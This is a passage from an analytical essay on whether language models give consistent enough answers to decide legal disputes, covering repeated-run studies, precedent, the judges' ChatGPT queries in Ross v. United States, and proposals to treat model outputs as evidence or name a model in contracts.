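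The most detailed study of repeated runs on rule-based decisions comes from two Reddit employees. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite check whether Reddit's rules supported a decision to keep or remove a post. They chose 100 contested cases and ran each 1,000 times at each of four temperatures. At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the model gave mixed results on 44 cases, meaning it found the decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of the runs.

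Half of the 100 cases had varied in an earlier check and half had been stable. In the full test, 62% of the cases that had varied gave mixed results, as did 26% of those that had been stable. A preliminary check can therefore help decide which cases to refer, though it can miss many unstable ones.

O'Herlihy and Català attribute most of the instability to ambiguous rules. Their best evidence is a separate test on 37,286 decisions from one community. Given only the rules' headings, the model classified the opposite decision as also possible in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions lowered this to 8.8%, and adding full explanations with examples and exceptions lowered it to 7.4%. Where a vague rule causes the instability, clarifying the rule may help more than rerunning the model.

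They then simulated a system that would automate decisions only in communities where the model found at least 90% of decisions defensible and at most 15% ambiguous. The system would automate 78.6% of decisions and refer the rest to people. The model considered 2.7% of the automated decisions indefensible, compared with 5.7% before the filter. The same model selected the communities and judged the results, so this doesn't show how many mistakes people would find. The simulation also referred whole communities to people, rather than the individual cases on which runs disagreed.

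Epstein's results seem to suggest the opposite. Epstein expected the panel to be least reliable where its members disagreed most, but the correlation between the spread of their ratings and changed outcomes was only 0.02. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes when the spread was narrow, 10.9% when it was medium and 10.5% when it was wide.

However, the two studies measured different things. In Epstein's test, an outcome "changed" when the panel's ruling and the rulebook gave different results on the same die roll. This depends on the roll and on how far the panel's median was from the rule. The median can be close to the rule even when the four models disagree widely, and far from it when they agree. The result is a good reason not to assume that a panel's spread identifies the rulings that need review, but it doesn't show whether those rulings would change on a second run.

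The Reddit study doesn't test that for verdicts either. It reports that decisions to keep or remove a post never flipped at the lowest temperature, but the model received each decision as part of its input and only had to assess it.

Disagreement between runs of a single model has better support as a warning sign. In the contract-labeling test, each of the four systems was much more accurate on the contracts where its labels matched across runs. A court that used this sign should vary the wording between runs, as it would for a vote.

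A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for rerunning the model. In the Reddit study, the model's confidence in its final label stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even on cases where the label reversed. Epstein's panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Referral also sends the close cases to people, who disagree about them too. Litigants would gain a judge who could question them and explain the decision, but another judge might decide an identical case differently.

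### Training for consistency

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) instead trained a small Llama model to respond more consistently to equivalent questions about jobs and investments. For example, one version of a question about choosing a college for a master's degree in AI ended with "I am a boy" and another with "I am a girl".

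The training method scores a group of answers and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here each group contained answers to different versions of the same question, and the score rewarded answers for being informative and for giving similar amounts of information across versions. The trained model's answers varied less than the original model's. The method is attractive for contested legal questions because it doesn't need an answer key, and those questions have none.

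Prabhune and colleagues define consistency in terms of entropy, which measures how much information an answer contains, not what it recommends. An opinion for the landlord can contain as much information as one for the tenant, so a consistency measure for legal answers would have to compare their conclusions directly.

Training a model only for consistency would create a problem, because it could earn a perfect score by ruling for the landlord in every tenancy dispute. Without an answer key, the training rewards consistent wrong answers as much as consistent correct ones. Adding cases with materially different facts, and rewarding the model for changing its answer when the law requires it, would reduce this risk. But someone would have to decide which factual changes should alter the answer, which is difficult when there are no agreed answers.

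### Giving the model less to decide

A court can also reduce variation by asking the model to decide less. In Epstein's experiment, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on the same moves twice. They changed 3% to 6% of outcomes on the second run when they started from the rulebook's target and could adjust the result, compared with 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves. Starting from the rulebook's target made both models much more consistent, but Epstein had no correct rulings to check them against. If the rulebook's target is too high, a model that stays close to it will be unfair in the same direction every time.

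An article in the National Law Review recommends splitting a long legal query into single-task prompts, because models were much more consistent on simple requests than on complex ones. It cautions that neither splitting the query nor running it repeatedly will eliminate inconsistency.

Chen and colleagues go further with LexGuard, which gives part of the decision to a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Language models first translate each statute into formal conditions, such as an act, an intention and a minimum amount stolen. Then two models, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defense, read the case and list the relevant facts and the statutes that might apply. The solver rejects any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet. If the two lists conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the models look at the facts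 again. A case takes about ten model calls and costs eight cents.

With the same facts and candidate statutes, the solver should always reach the same result, so the remaining variation enters mainly when the models read the case. LexGuard was more stable than GPT-5.2 alone under attacks that should have made no difference, but it still changed its answer about three times in four.

It was also more likely than GPT-5.2 to change its answer when a material fact changed (84% against 74%), so its stability did not come from ignoring legally relevant changes. When a case involved easily confused statutes, it identified exactly the right ones 89% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Of the remedies tested on legal questions, this one has the best evidence that consistency and accuracy improved together.

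However, the formal conditions are a new source of consistent error. If a model leaves an exception out of its translation of a statute, the solver will apply the statute without that exception in every case. Chen and colleagues test their translations on known cases, which should catch some of these mistakes. They also acknowledge that LexGuard can't yet handle case law or capture deliberately vague rules. For example, to translate "No vehicles in the park", the translator would have to decide in advance whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Every cyclist would then get the same answer, but the translator would have settled the question without hearing any cyclist's arguments.

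### Arbitrus

The strongest claim of consistency comes from the makers of a commercial product, Arbitrus. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, agree with Choi that language models give different answers when someone rewords a legal question. They propose using a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. They report that Arbitrus, their classifier, gave perfectly consistent answers in a "mini-Choi test", with no hallucinations.

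A classifier avoids one source of variation because it reaches a result without writing an analysis word by word. But its input is still the text of the question, so a change in wording could change the category it assigns to a case. Perfect consistency across rewordings would therefore be an achievement if independent researchers could reproduce it on a wide range of disputes.

*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), an earlier article by the makers of Arbitrus, reports a test on 100 invented arbitration cases that found no hallucinations and two unsupported sources. Gandall is the chief executive and McLaren the chief technology officer of the company that owns Arbitrus. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) notes that the developers ran the test themselves. One hostile reply, Letters Blogatory's *Against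 whatever this is* (2025), raises the possibility that the article is an elaborate joke.

Consistency alone would not show that Arbitrus decides cases well. Jev, which also chooses from fixed options, was the most consistent system in the larger contract-labeling test but the least accurate.

Kieffaber et al. reply that a judge's highest aim should be "amendable consistency". Presumably they mean that people can find and correct a predictable mistake but can't plan around a judge who might rule either way. This argument is strong when applied to contracts between companies, because if both sides know that the arbitrator reads "delivery" to mean arrival at the port, they can use a different word in their next contract.

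It is weaker for a party already in a dispute, who can't rewrite the contract, and for a consumer who signs a company's standard terms. A company that brings hundreds of similar cases can learn the system's mistakes and draft its terms to exploit them, while each customer may use the system only once.

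## Whether inconsistent answers can work as precedent

People can plan around a predictable decision even if they think it is wrong. Courts provide this predictability even though judges disagree, because the legal system treats one decision as final for the parties and as a guide for later cases. A court could in principle use a model under the same rules, and the model's inconsistency would then matter only at some stages.

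### How a divided court gives one answer

In September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a car in Washington, D.C., for more than an hour while the temperature reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The car was in the shade of a tree, with all four windows open three to five inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon did not look distressed. The majority held that common knowledge about hot cars could not fill these gaps in the evidence.

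Counting the trial judge, four judges considered the evidence, and they split evenly on whether it was enough. A different panel might have upheld the conviction, but the case has one result, an acquittal. The prosecution could ask the full court to reconsider, but it could not resubmit the case to three other judges for a better answer.

The legal institutions around that result make it stable. Named judges signed a public opinion with reasons that others can criticize, and the dissent is published with it. The judges answer for their conduct in office. The decision ends the dispute between the parties, which lawyers call finality. It also binds trial courts and later panels in similar cases until the full court overrules it or the legislature changes the statute.

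A precedent binds later judges because a court decided it, whether or not they find the reasoning convincing. Judge Newsom, for example, followed his court's earlier decisions on pointing a gun at a cashier although he thought they were wrong. Not everything in an opinion is binding, however. The *Ross* majority wrote that some dogs left in such heat for that long would suffer, so a prosecutor with a thermometer reading or a veterinarian's report could win the next case.

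Precedent requires only that everyone knows which decision counts. It can work even if another judge would have reached a different result, or the same judge would reach a different one next month. When a model gives opposed answers to the same text, neither answer outranks the other. A court could make the first answer authoritative by recording it and following it from then on, and the resulting rule would be as stable as any other.

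If 100 people bring identical claims to a model whose answer favors the claimant in 90% of runs, and each gets a separate run, about ten will lose. If a court applies the first answer to everyone, the expected number of losers is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that nobody loses and a 10% chance that everybody does. Following precedent removes the unequal treatment without making the average result more accurate. It also makes the first decision far more important, which is a good reason to provide for argument, written reasons and a right of appeal in that case.

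### Chance in the first decision

Judges may not decide even close cases by tossing a coin. James Shull, a Virginia judge, tossed a coin when two parents could not agree on who would get the better part of a holiday with their child. He first defended this as a way to push the parents to settle and to show them that his own award "would be as random as a coin toss". He later conceded that the toss was wrong.

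Justice Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, wrote for the state's Supreme Court that a coin toss suggests courts decide serious matters without regard to evidence or law. The court removed Shull from office for tossing a coin, for privately telephoning a hospital about a disputed fact, and for twice making a woman lower her pants in court to show a wound, which it considered even worse than the coin toss. Grimmelmann and colleagues list other judges, in Louisiana, New York and Michigan, who were sanctioned for using a coin, or pretending to, in decisions about guilt, jail time and Christmas custody.

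Keenan's objection applies only partly to a model, because a model's answer usually depends on the evidence and the law. A model that favors one side in 90% of runs is responding to something in the case. But when Gemini split ten to ten on the Colorado records, chance determined which side won, even though each answer discussed the law. The losing party would receive reasons that did not explain its loss, because the same text had produced equally good reasons for the opposite result.

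A few legal scholars defend lotteries for the small number of cases that legal reasons can't settle. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite Adam Samaha, who argues that random choice may sometimes be the better option in such cases, partly because it treats the parties equally. Such a lottery would be open, with known odds and one draw, whereas a single run of a model has unknown odds, and a reader of the answer can't tell that chance played any part. Shull's toss was more transparent in this respect. A court could remove the difference by running the model many times and publishing the split, but it would then have to explain why a model should decide a question on which its answers split ten to ten.

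Chance also determines which judges hear an appeal, but those judges have to commit themselves. Lawyers can question them at a hearing, and they are expected to decide the next similar case the same way or explain why not. A model's ruling for Colorado doesn't bind it to do either when the next user sends the same question.

Precedent also doesn't protect most litigants from inconsistent decisions. In the United States, one trial judge's decision does not generally bind another, and few small claims or eviction cases are appealed. If courts used models to decide such cases, tenants with identical leases could keep getting different results at the rates calculated earlier, with no appellate decision to settle the question.

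### Deciding whether a later case is like an earlier one

After a court settles a question, judges still have to decide which later cases the ruling covers. In *Ross*, judges used ChatGPT for part of this task. The same court had reversed a conviction for leaving a dog outside in the cold in *Jordan v. United States* (1970), because no witness had testified that the dog would suffer in the shelter provided. The *Ross* majority thought *Jordan* required similar evidence about Cinnamon, the dog left in a car. Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought the cases differed because everyone knows that hot cars are dangerous to dogs, while the danger of cold weather depends on the circumstances.

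Grimmelmann and colleagues recount that, to support the distinction, Deahl and his clerks asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98 degrees with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT answered with an unequivocal yes. When they asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, its answers amounted to "it depends". Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, but he counted its answers in his favor.

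The majority replied by asking ChatGPT to value a car like the one in *Long v. United States* (2017), where the court had held that the evidence did not prove a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car would have been worth between $3,000 and $5,000. Judge Shanker concluded that ChatGPT's certainty did not match what the court had required as proof in at least one earlier case.

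The two sides in *Ross* did not get opposite answers from ChatGPT to the same question, although the case is known for judges using it against each other. The majority asked only about the price of the Intrepid, though Arbel and Hoffman describe the judges as trading queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge.

Deahl then added the criminal standard of proof to both questions. According to the National Law Review, ChatGPT answered that the Intrepid was probably worth more than $1,000, but that whether this was true beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors. It still answered yes for the dog. The answer about the car changed, but it would be wrong to count that as a failure, because a criminal conviction requires more than a probable value.

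A more serious problem is that the question about the dog gave the temperature, the time and the open windows but not the shade, which was central to the majority's reasoning. The majority cited a Department of Energy web page according to which air under trees can be as much as 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby blacktop. On that estimate, the car might have been at 73 degrees. The majority did not vouch for the figure, but argued that common sense can be wrong and that a trial is the place to find out. The question also did not mention that Cinnamon had looked fine after about forty minutes. With those facts, ChatGPT might have answered "it depends", as it did for the German shepherd, or it might still have said yes.

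The judges also disagreed about which facts were relevant in other states' cases. Courts in New Hampshire, Vermont and Ohio had upheld convictions for leaving dogs in hot cars. The majority distinguished these cases because the dogs had shown symptoms such as swollen tongues or a high body temperature. Deahl pointed out that those dogs had spent less time in the car, on cooler days. A prompt that listed hours in the car and outdoor temperatures would make *Ross* look like an easier case for conviction than those three, and one that listed symptoms would make it look harder.

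Applying a precedent is largely a matter of deciding which facts make two cases alike, and a model can weigh only the facts it receives, so whoever writes such a prompt has already done much of the legal work. Even with a complete and neutral description, chance could still lead to different results in like cases. If a model recognized in 95% of runs that a precedent covered a case, and the result depended on this, two later litigants in the same position would get different results 9.5% of the time. A model that misstates what the earlier court held, as GPT-4 often did in the audit of federal cases, would do worse.

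### When a model version disappears

*Jordan* was 54 years old when the court took up Ross's appeal, and nobody needed to ask the judges who decided it what they would have thought about Cinnamon. A recorded decision can still be used after the people who made it are gone. It would also stand if a model the court had used were later withdrawn, provided the judge's own reasons were enough to support it.

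A model's withdrawal matters more when its answer is part of the support for a ruling. Waldon and colleagues point out that companies keep changing their commercial chatbots, and that recording the date of a query doesn't let anyone reach the same model later. Nobody can call such a model "to the stand", as they put it, and a court of appeals can't examine it either. A court of appeals can't repeat a trial judge's thinking, but it does review the judge's reasons. If one of those reasons is that ChatGPT gave a certain answer, the losing party should be able to find out whether it would have given the opposite answer to a fairer question.

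The larger difference is that a new judge must follow the old judge's precedents, while nothing requires a new model's answers to match its predecessor's. In the dispute over the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, OpenAI's replacement model reversed the original's strong preference. A court that overrules a precedent does so openly and explains why, but a company that updates a model can change the answers to thousands of legal questions without knowing it.

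### Whether legal answers can be tested at all

The objections so far would disappear if a model always gave the same answer and never changed, but the central argument of Grimmelmann and colleagues would remain. They accept that robustness is necessary, but argue that a perfectly robust method can still measure the wrong thing. A rule that every contract favors the party with the longer name would be easy to apply and completely predictable, but nobody would accept it as law.

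To show that a method measures legal meaning, a researcher has to compare its answers with ones already known to be right, and legal interpretation has no agreed benchmark. Grimmelmann and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment by Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who gave Anthropic's Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude agreed with the Court in 27 (73%). In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude more persuasive than the justices. He may have been right, but someone who prefers Claude's answers to the Court's can no longer use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

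A survey can serve as a benchmark for what ordinary people understand by a word. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5's answers about the meaning of statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Three of their four ways of asking the model gave results that differed significantly from the survey. This is a fair test, but it is useful only to those who agree that a survey should determine what a statute means.

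Arbel and Hoffman designed their hidden-term experiment partly to answer this argument. They asked what the parties had written, and the experiment is a good answer for that question because the removed clause serves as the benchmark. It is a weaker answer for a contract that never had such a clause, since the parties may not have thought about the problem or may have avoided it because they disagreed. It does not apply to the Colorado appeal, where no hidden text would show whether the statute was broader than necessary.

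Grimmelmann and colleagues see more promise in routine cases, where a large body of precedent provides answers to test against. They suggest, for instance, that a model could look for common invalid clauses in rental agreements, and that researchers could check it against a curated set of similar agreements. It makes sense for precedent to come first, because researchers can measure how well a model follows the courts only on questions that courts have settled many times. They have no such benchmark for unsettled questions, which are the ones that need new precedent.

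They also argue that a legal decision gets its authority from the process behind it, and that a well-written opinion is only evidence of that process. A correct proof is still correct if the mathematician says it came in a dream, but a ruling loses its authority if the judge says the same, however good the written opinion is. A jury gives no reasons, yet people accept its verdict because of how jurors are chosen and how they deliberate.

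But judges' opinions do not always reveal what moved them, as the war crimes experiment showed. That weakens the contrast but does not remove it, because a judge with a conflict of interest has to step aside and one who decides cases by tossing coins faces discipline. The jury example can also support the use of models. Two juries might decide the same case differently, and no one has calibrated them against a correct answer. If people can accept that, they could come to accept a procedure that includes a model. Grimmelmann and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they treat authority as a matter of social practice and object to what models can offer now.

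### Treating the answer as evidence

Arbel and Hoffman want lawyers to offer a model's answer as evidence about a contract, which the other side can attack. Like other careful defenders of these tools, they don't ask courts to treat the answer as a judgment. They add that human judgment also varies, and that a model's uncertainty has the advantage of being measurable. A lawyer can quickly run the same prompt twenty times to see how much the answers vary, whereas a judge can't hear the same case twenty times with a fresh mind.

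They illustrate the procedure with the dispute over forecast quantities of bottles. The manufacturer's lawyer asks a model what the missing term would have been, and it gives, for example, an 87% probability that the forecast was binding. The lawyer discloses the query, and the buyer's lawyer runs another, perhaps on a different model. The judge then considers whether either question was loaded, and can require further tests or appoint a neutral expert.

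Arbel and Hoffman propose four rules. Whoever offers an answer must disclose everything needed to repeat the query and describe how the model was deployed, including whether it could search the web or see earlier chats. Courts should punish fabricated outputs severely. They should also decide at the outset whether a model's answer is useful for the kind of gap in question.

Waldon and colleagues offer a checklist that overlaps with these rules but is more demanding. They recommend open models, full records of the settings, several models and several wordings, independent checks of factual claims, and help from experts. They think judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means, so they offer the checklist as a minimum standard in case someone later justifies the practice. They would prefer that judges use models to find arguments they had overlooked, where variation between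 answers is an advantage.

The footnote about the Dodge Intrepid shows how far an actual court was from either standard.

| Item | Disclosure rules | Checklist | Majority's footnote in *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Required | Required | Given |
| Model and version | Required | Required | "ChatGPT" only |
| Settings | Required | Required | Not given |
| Web access or earlier chats | Required | Start from a blank session | Not given |
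| Several wordings | If the court asks for them | Required, with every response | One wording |
| A model that others can keep and rerun | Not required | Recommended | No |

Neither proposal sets a number of runs, so a lawyer could repeat a query until the answer is favorable. If the client wins in only one run in ten, the lawyer has an 88% chance of getting at least one favorable answer in twenty tries. The lawyer could then satisfy the rule about repeating the query by disclosing the prompt and settings of one favorable run, without disclosing the other nineteen runs. The opponent could expose this selection fairly easily by rerunning the prompt and finding the usual answer.

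Prompt shopping is harder to expose, because the chosen prompt may produce the favorable answer every time. For example, Judge Newsom had asked for "the ordinary meaning" of "physically restrained" and concluded that it involves tangible force. Waldon and colleagues instead asked Ministral, a small open model, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase in ordinary English, and its list included feeling held back emotionally. This is arguably a different question, since it presupposes more than one meaning, but a judge might not notice, and a lawyer could defend it as neutral.

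Grimmelmann and colleagues found a larger effect from a change that is harder to call a different question. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 Newsom's questions about the trampoline 1,000 times, and two-thirds of its clear answers were yes. With a casual wording that began "whats landscaping mean?", the share fell to one-seventh. The model is old, but the example shows why the opponent needs to try other wordings as well as repeat the disclosed one.

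If both lawyers try prompts until they get the answer they want, the judge will receive two opposite answers that are each easy to reproduce. This is still useful because it shows that the model's answers do not settle the matter. It would be more useful if both sides had to hand over a log of every query, or if the court fixed the wordings and the number of runs before anyone saw an answer. Arbel and Hoffman expect full-scale fights over conflicting model answers to be rare because answers in ordinary disputes will be stable. That seems plausible for ordinary disputes, but litigants in close cases will have the most reason to fight over a prompt.

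Existing rules of evidence supply part of what is needed. Federal Rule 702 requires that expert testimony come from reliable principles and methods, and Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, but neither specifies how often a model must give the same answer before a court may rely on it. A party that offers a model's answer has to defend it at trial, as Grimmelmann and colleagues note, but a judge who consults a model in chambers does not. In *Ross*, the appellate judges made the queries themselves. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a judge who wants case-specific evidence from a model should tell the parties in advance, because the judge has in effect commissioned an expert report that nobody can cross-examine.

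Courts outside the United States face the same question. Waldon and colleagues report that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have used chatbots to interpret law, and that judges in several other countries have used them for other purposes. Private arbitration offers even less protection, because courts review awards on narrow grounds and an award does not bind later parties. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, the petitioner alleged that an arbitrator had ChatGPT write parts of the award. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use of ChatGPT would have been improper.

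### Choosing a model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman would also let companies agree on a model in advance. What they call a Choice of Model clause says that a named model, used under a specified protocol, will resolve disputes about missing or ambiguous terms in the first instance. The model's answer would have authority because the parties consented to it, much like an arbitrator's decision, and it would bind only them.

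Contracts already incorporate outside standards. Derivatives contracts use an industry association's definitions, and one 2021 agreement uses Merriam-Webster's dictionary for any word it does not define. When such a reference has no date, courts may take it to include later revisions. Arbel and Hoffman would apply the same default to models, so that a clause naming "Model X" would include its successors unless the parties said otherwise.

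The default suits dictionaries better than models. A new dictionary edition changes a limited number of entries, which anyone can compare with the old ones, and the old edition remains available. If the Famiglios' agreement had contained a clause that followed OpenAI's models, its meaning could have changed when the company replaced one model with another, possibly moving millions of dollars from one spouse to the other. The parties would not have agreed to either result.

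The parties could instead freeze the model version, but the clause is useless if the provider withdraws that version before a dispute arises. With an open model, the parties could store a copy and the software to run it, which is a strong practical argument for the first item on Waldon and colleagues' checklist. A stored model would still need fixed settings and arithmetic to give repeatable answers. It would also become outdated over a long contract, though the parties might prefer that to unexpected changes in the model.

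Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to run the contract through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. If both accept the prediction and leave the gap alone, their silence looks like agreement. They acknowledge that silence can also be strategic, when one side dislikes the prediction but does not want to reopen the negotiation. If the model is unstable, silence can also reflect a misunderstanding. When the two sides run the model separately and its stability on the question is 70%, they will see different predictions 42% of the time, and each may sign believing that the other has accepted its reading.

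The parties could avoid this by running the model together and attaching its predictions to the contract. But they would then have written the missing terms themselves, which is close to what Grimmelmann and colleagues recommend. They argue that wording and formatting choices affect the outcome so often, and depend so much on the particular dispute, that parties who could specify them all in advance might as well negotiate the dispute itself.

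This goes somewhat too far, because the parties could agree on a general procedure, such as a vote over many neutral rewordings, without foreseeing any particular dispute. But someone would still have to describe the dispute to the model when it arose, and each side would describe it differently. Arbel and Hoffman advise parties who use a panel of models to also specify what happens in a tie, because their own panel of six gave no answer on eight of 119 contracts when they required a strict majority.

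### One error in thousands of cases

A perfectly stable model would end most of these problems, but it would repeat any mistake in every similar case. Suppose courts use one model in 50,000 contract cases, and it is always right except about one kind of clause, which appears in 2% of them. It will decide those 1,000 cases wrongly, all in the same direction. Judges who each erred independently in 10% of cases would make 5,000 mistakes, but they would correctly decide about 900 of the 1,000 cases with that clause.

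The model is better on average in this example, and a court system might reasonably prefer it. But its errors affect people who have something in common, possibly that their dealings differ from the majority's. Arbel and Hoffman warn that a model may miss the social context of unusual deals. One of their examples is a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether the hotel had to hold a second Passover Seder, a point on which Orthodox and Reform practices differed. A model that assumed the more common practice would make the same mistake for every litigant in the smaller community.

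A bad precedent also repeats one error in every case it covers. But the error is public, so lawyers know which decision to attack. Other courts may also refuse to follow it, as federal appeals courts have refused to follow one another's decisions in cases about pointed guns. If all courts consulted one model, they would lose this disagreement as a warning of error. Using models from different companies might not restore it, because their errors are correlated.

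Unikowsky, who thinks a single model could make the courts more predictable, suggests adding a "random ideological factor" to its answers to restore some diversity. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that judges with different outlooks are valuable because they approach a case differently, even when they all reach the same result. Random variation would produce disagreement without the reasons that make a dissent worth reading. Unikowsky's other suggestion is better. He would have the model indicate when different legal philosophies would lead to different results, so a judge would then know there was a choice to make.

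Someone also has to be able to correct the model. When a higher court overrules a precedent, lower courts must follow the new rule. A model might keep applying the old one, because its training data may contain hundreds of decisions that used it. The court would have to supply the new ruling with every question and check that the answers had changed. This check seems necessary because Arbel and Hoffman's models often kept predicting the usual clause after the contract had been rewritten to favor the other side.
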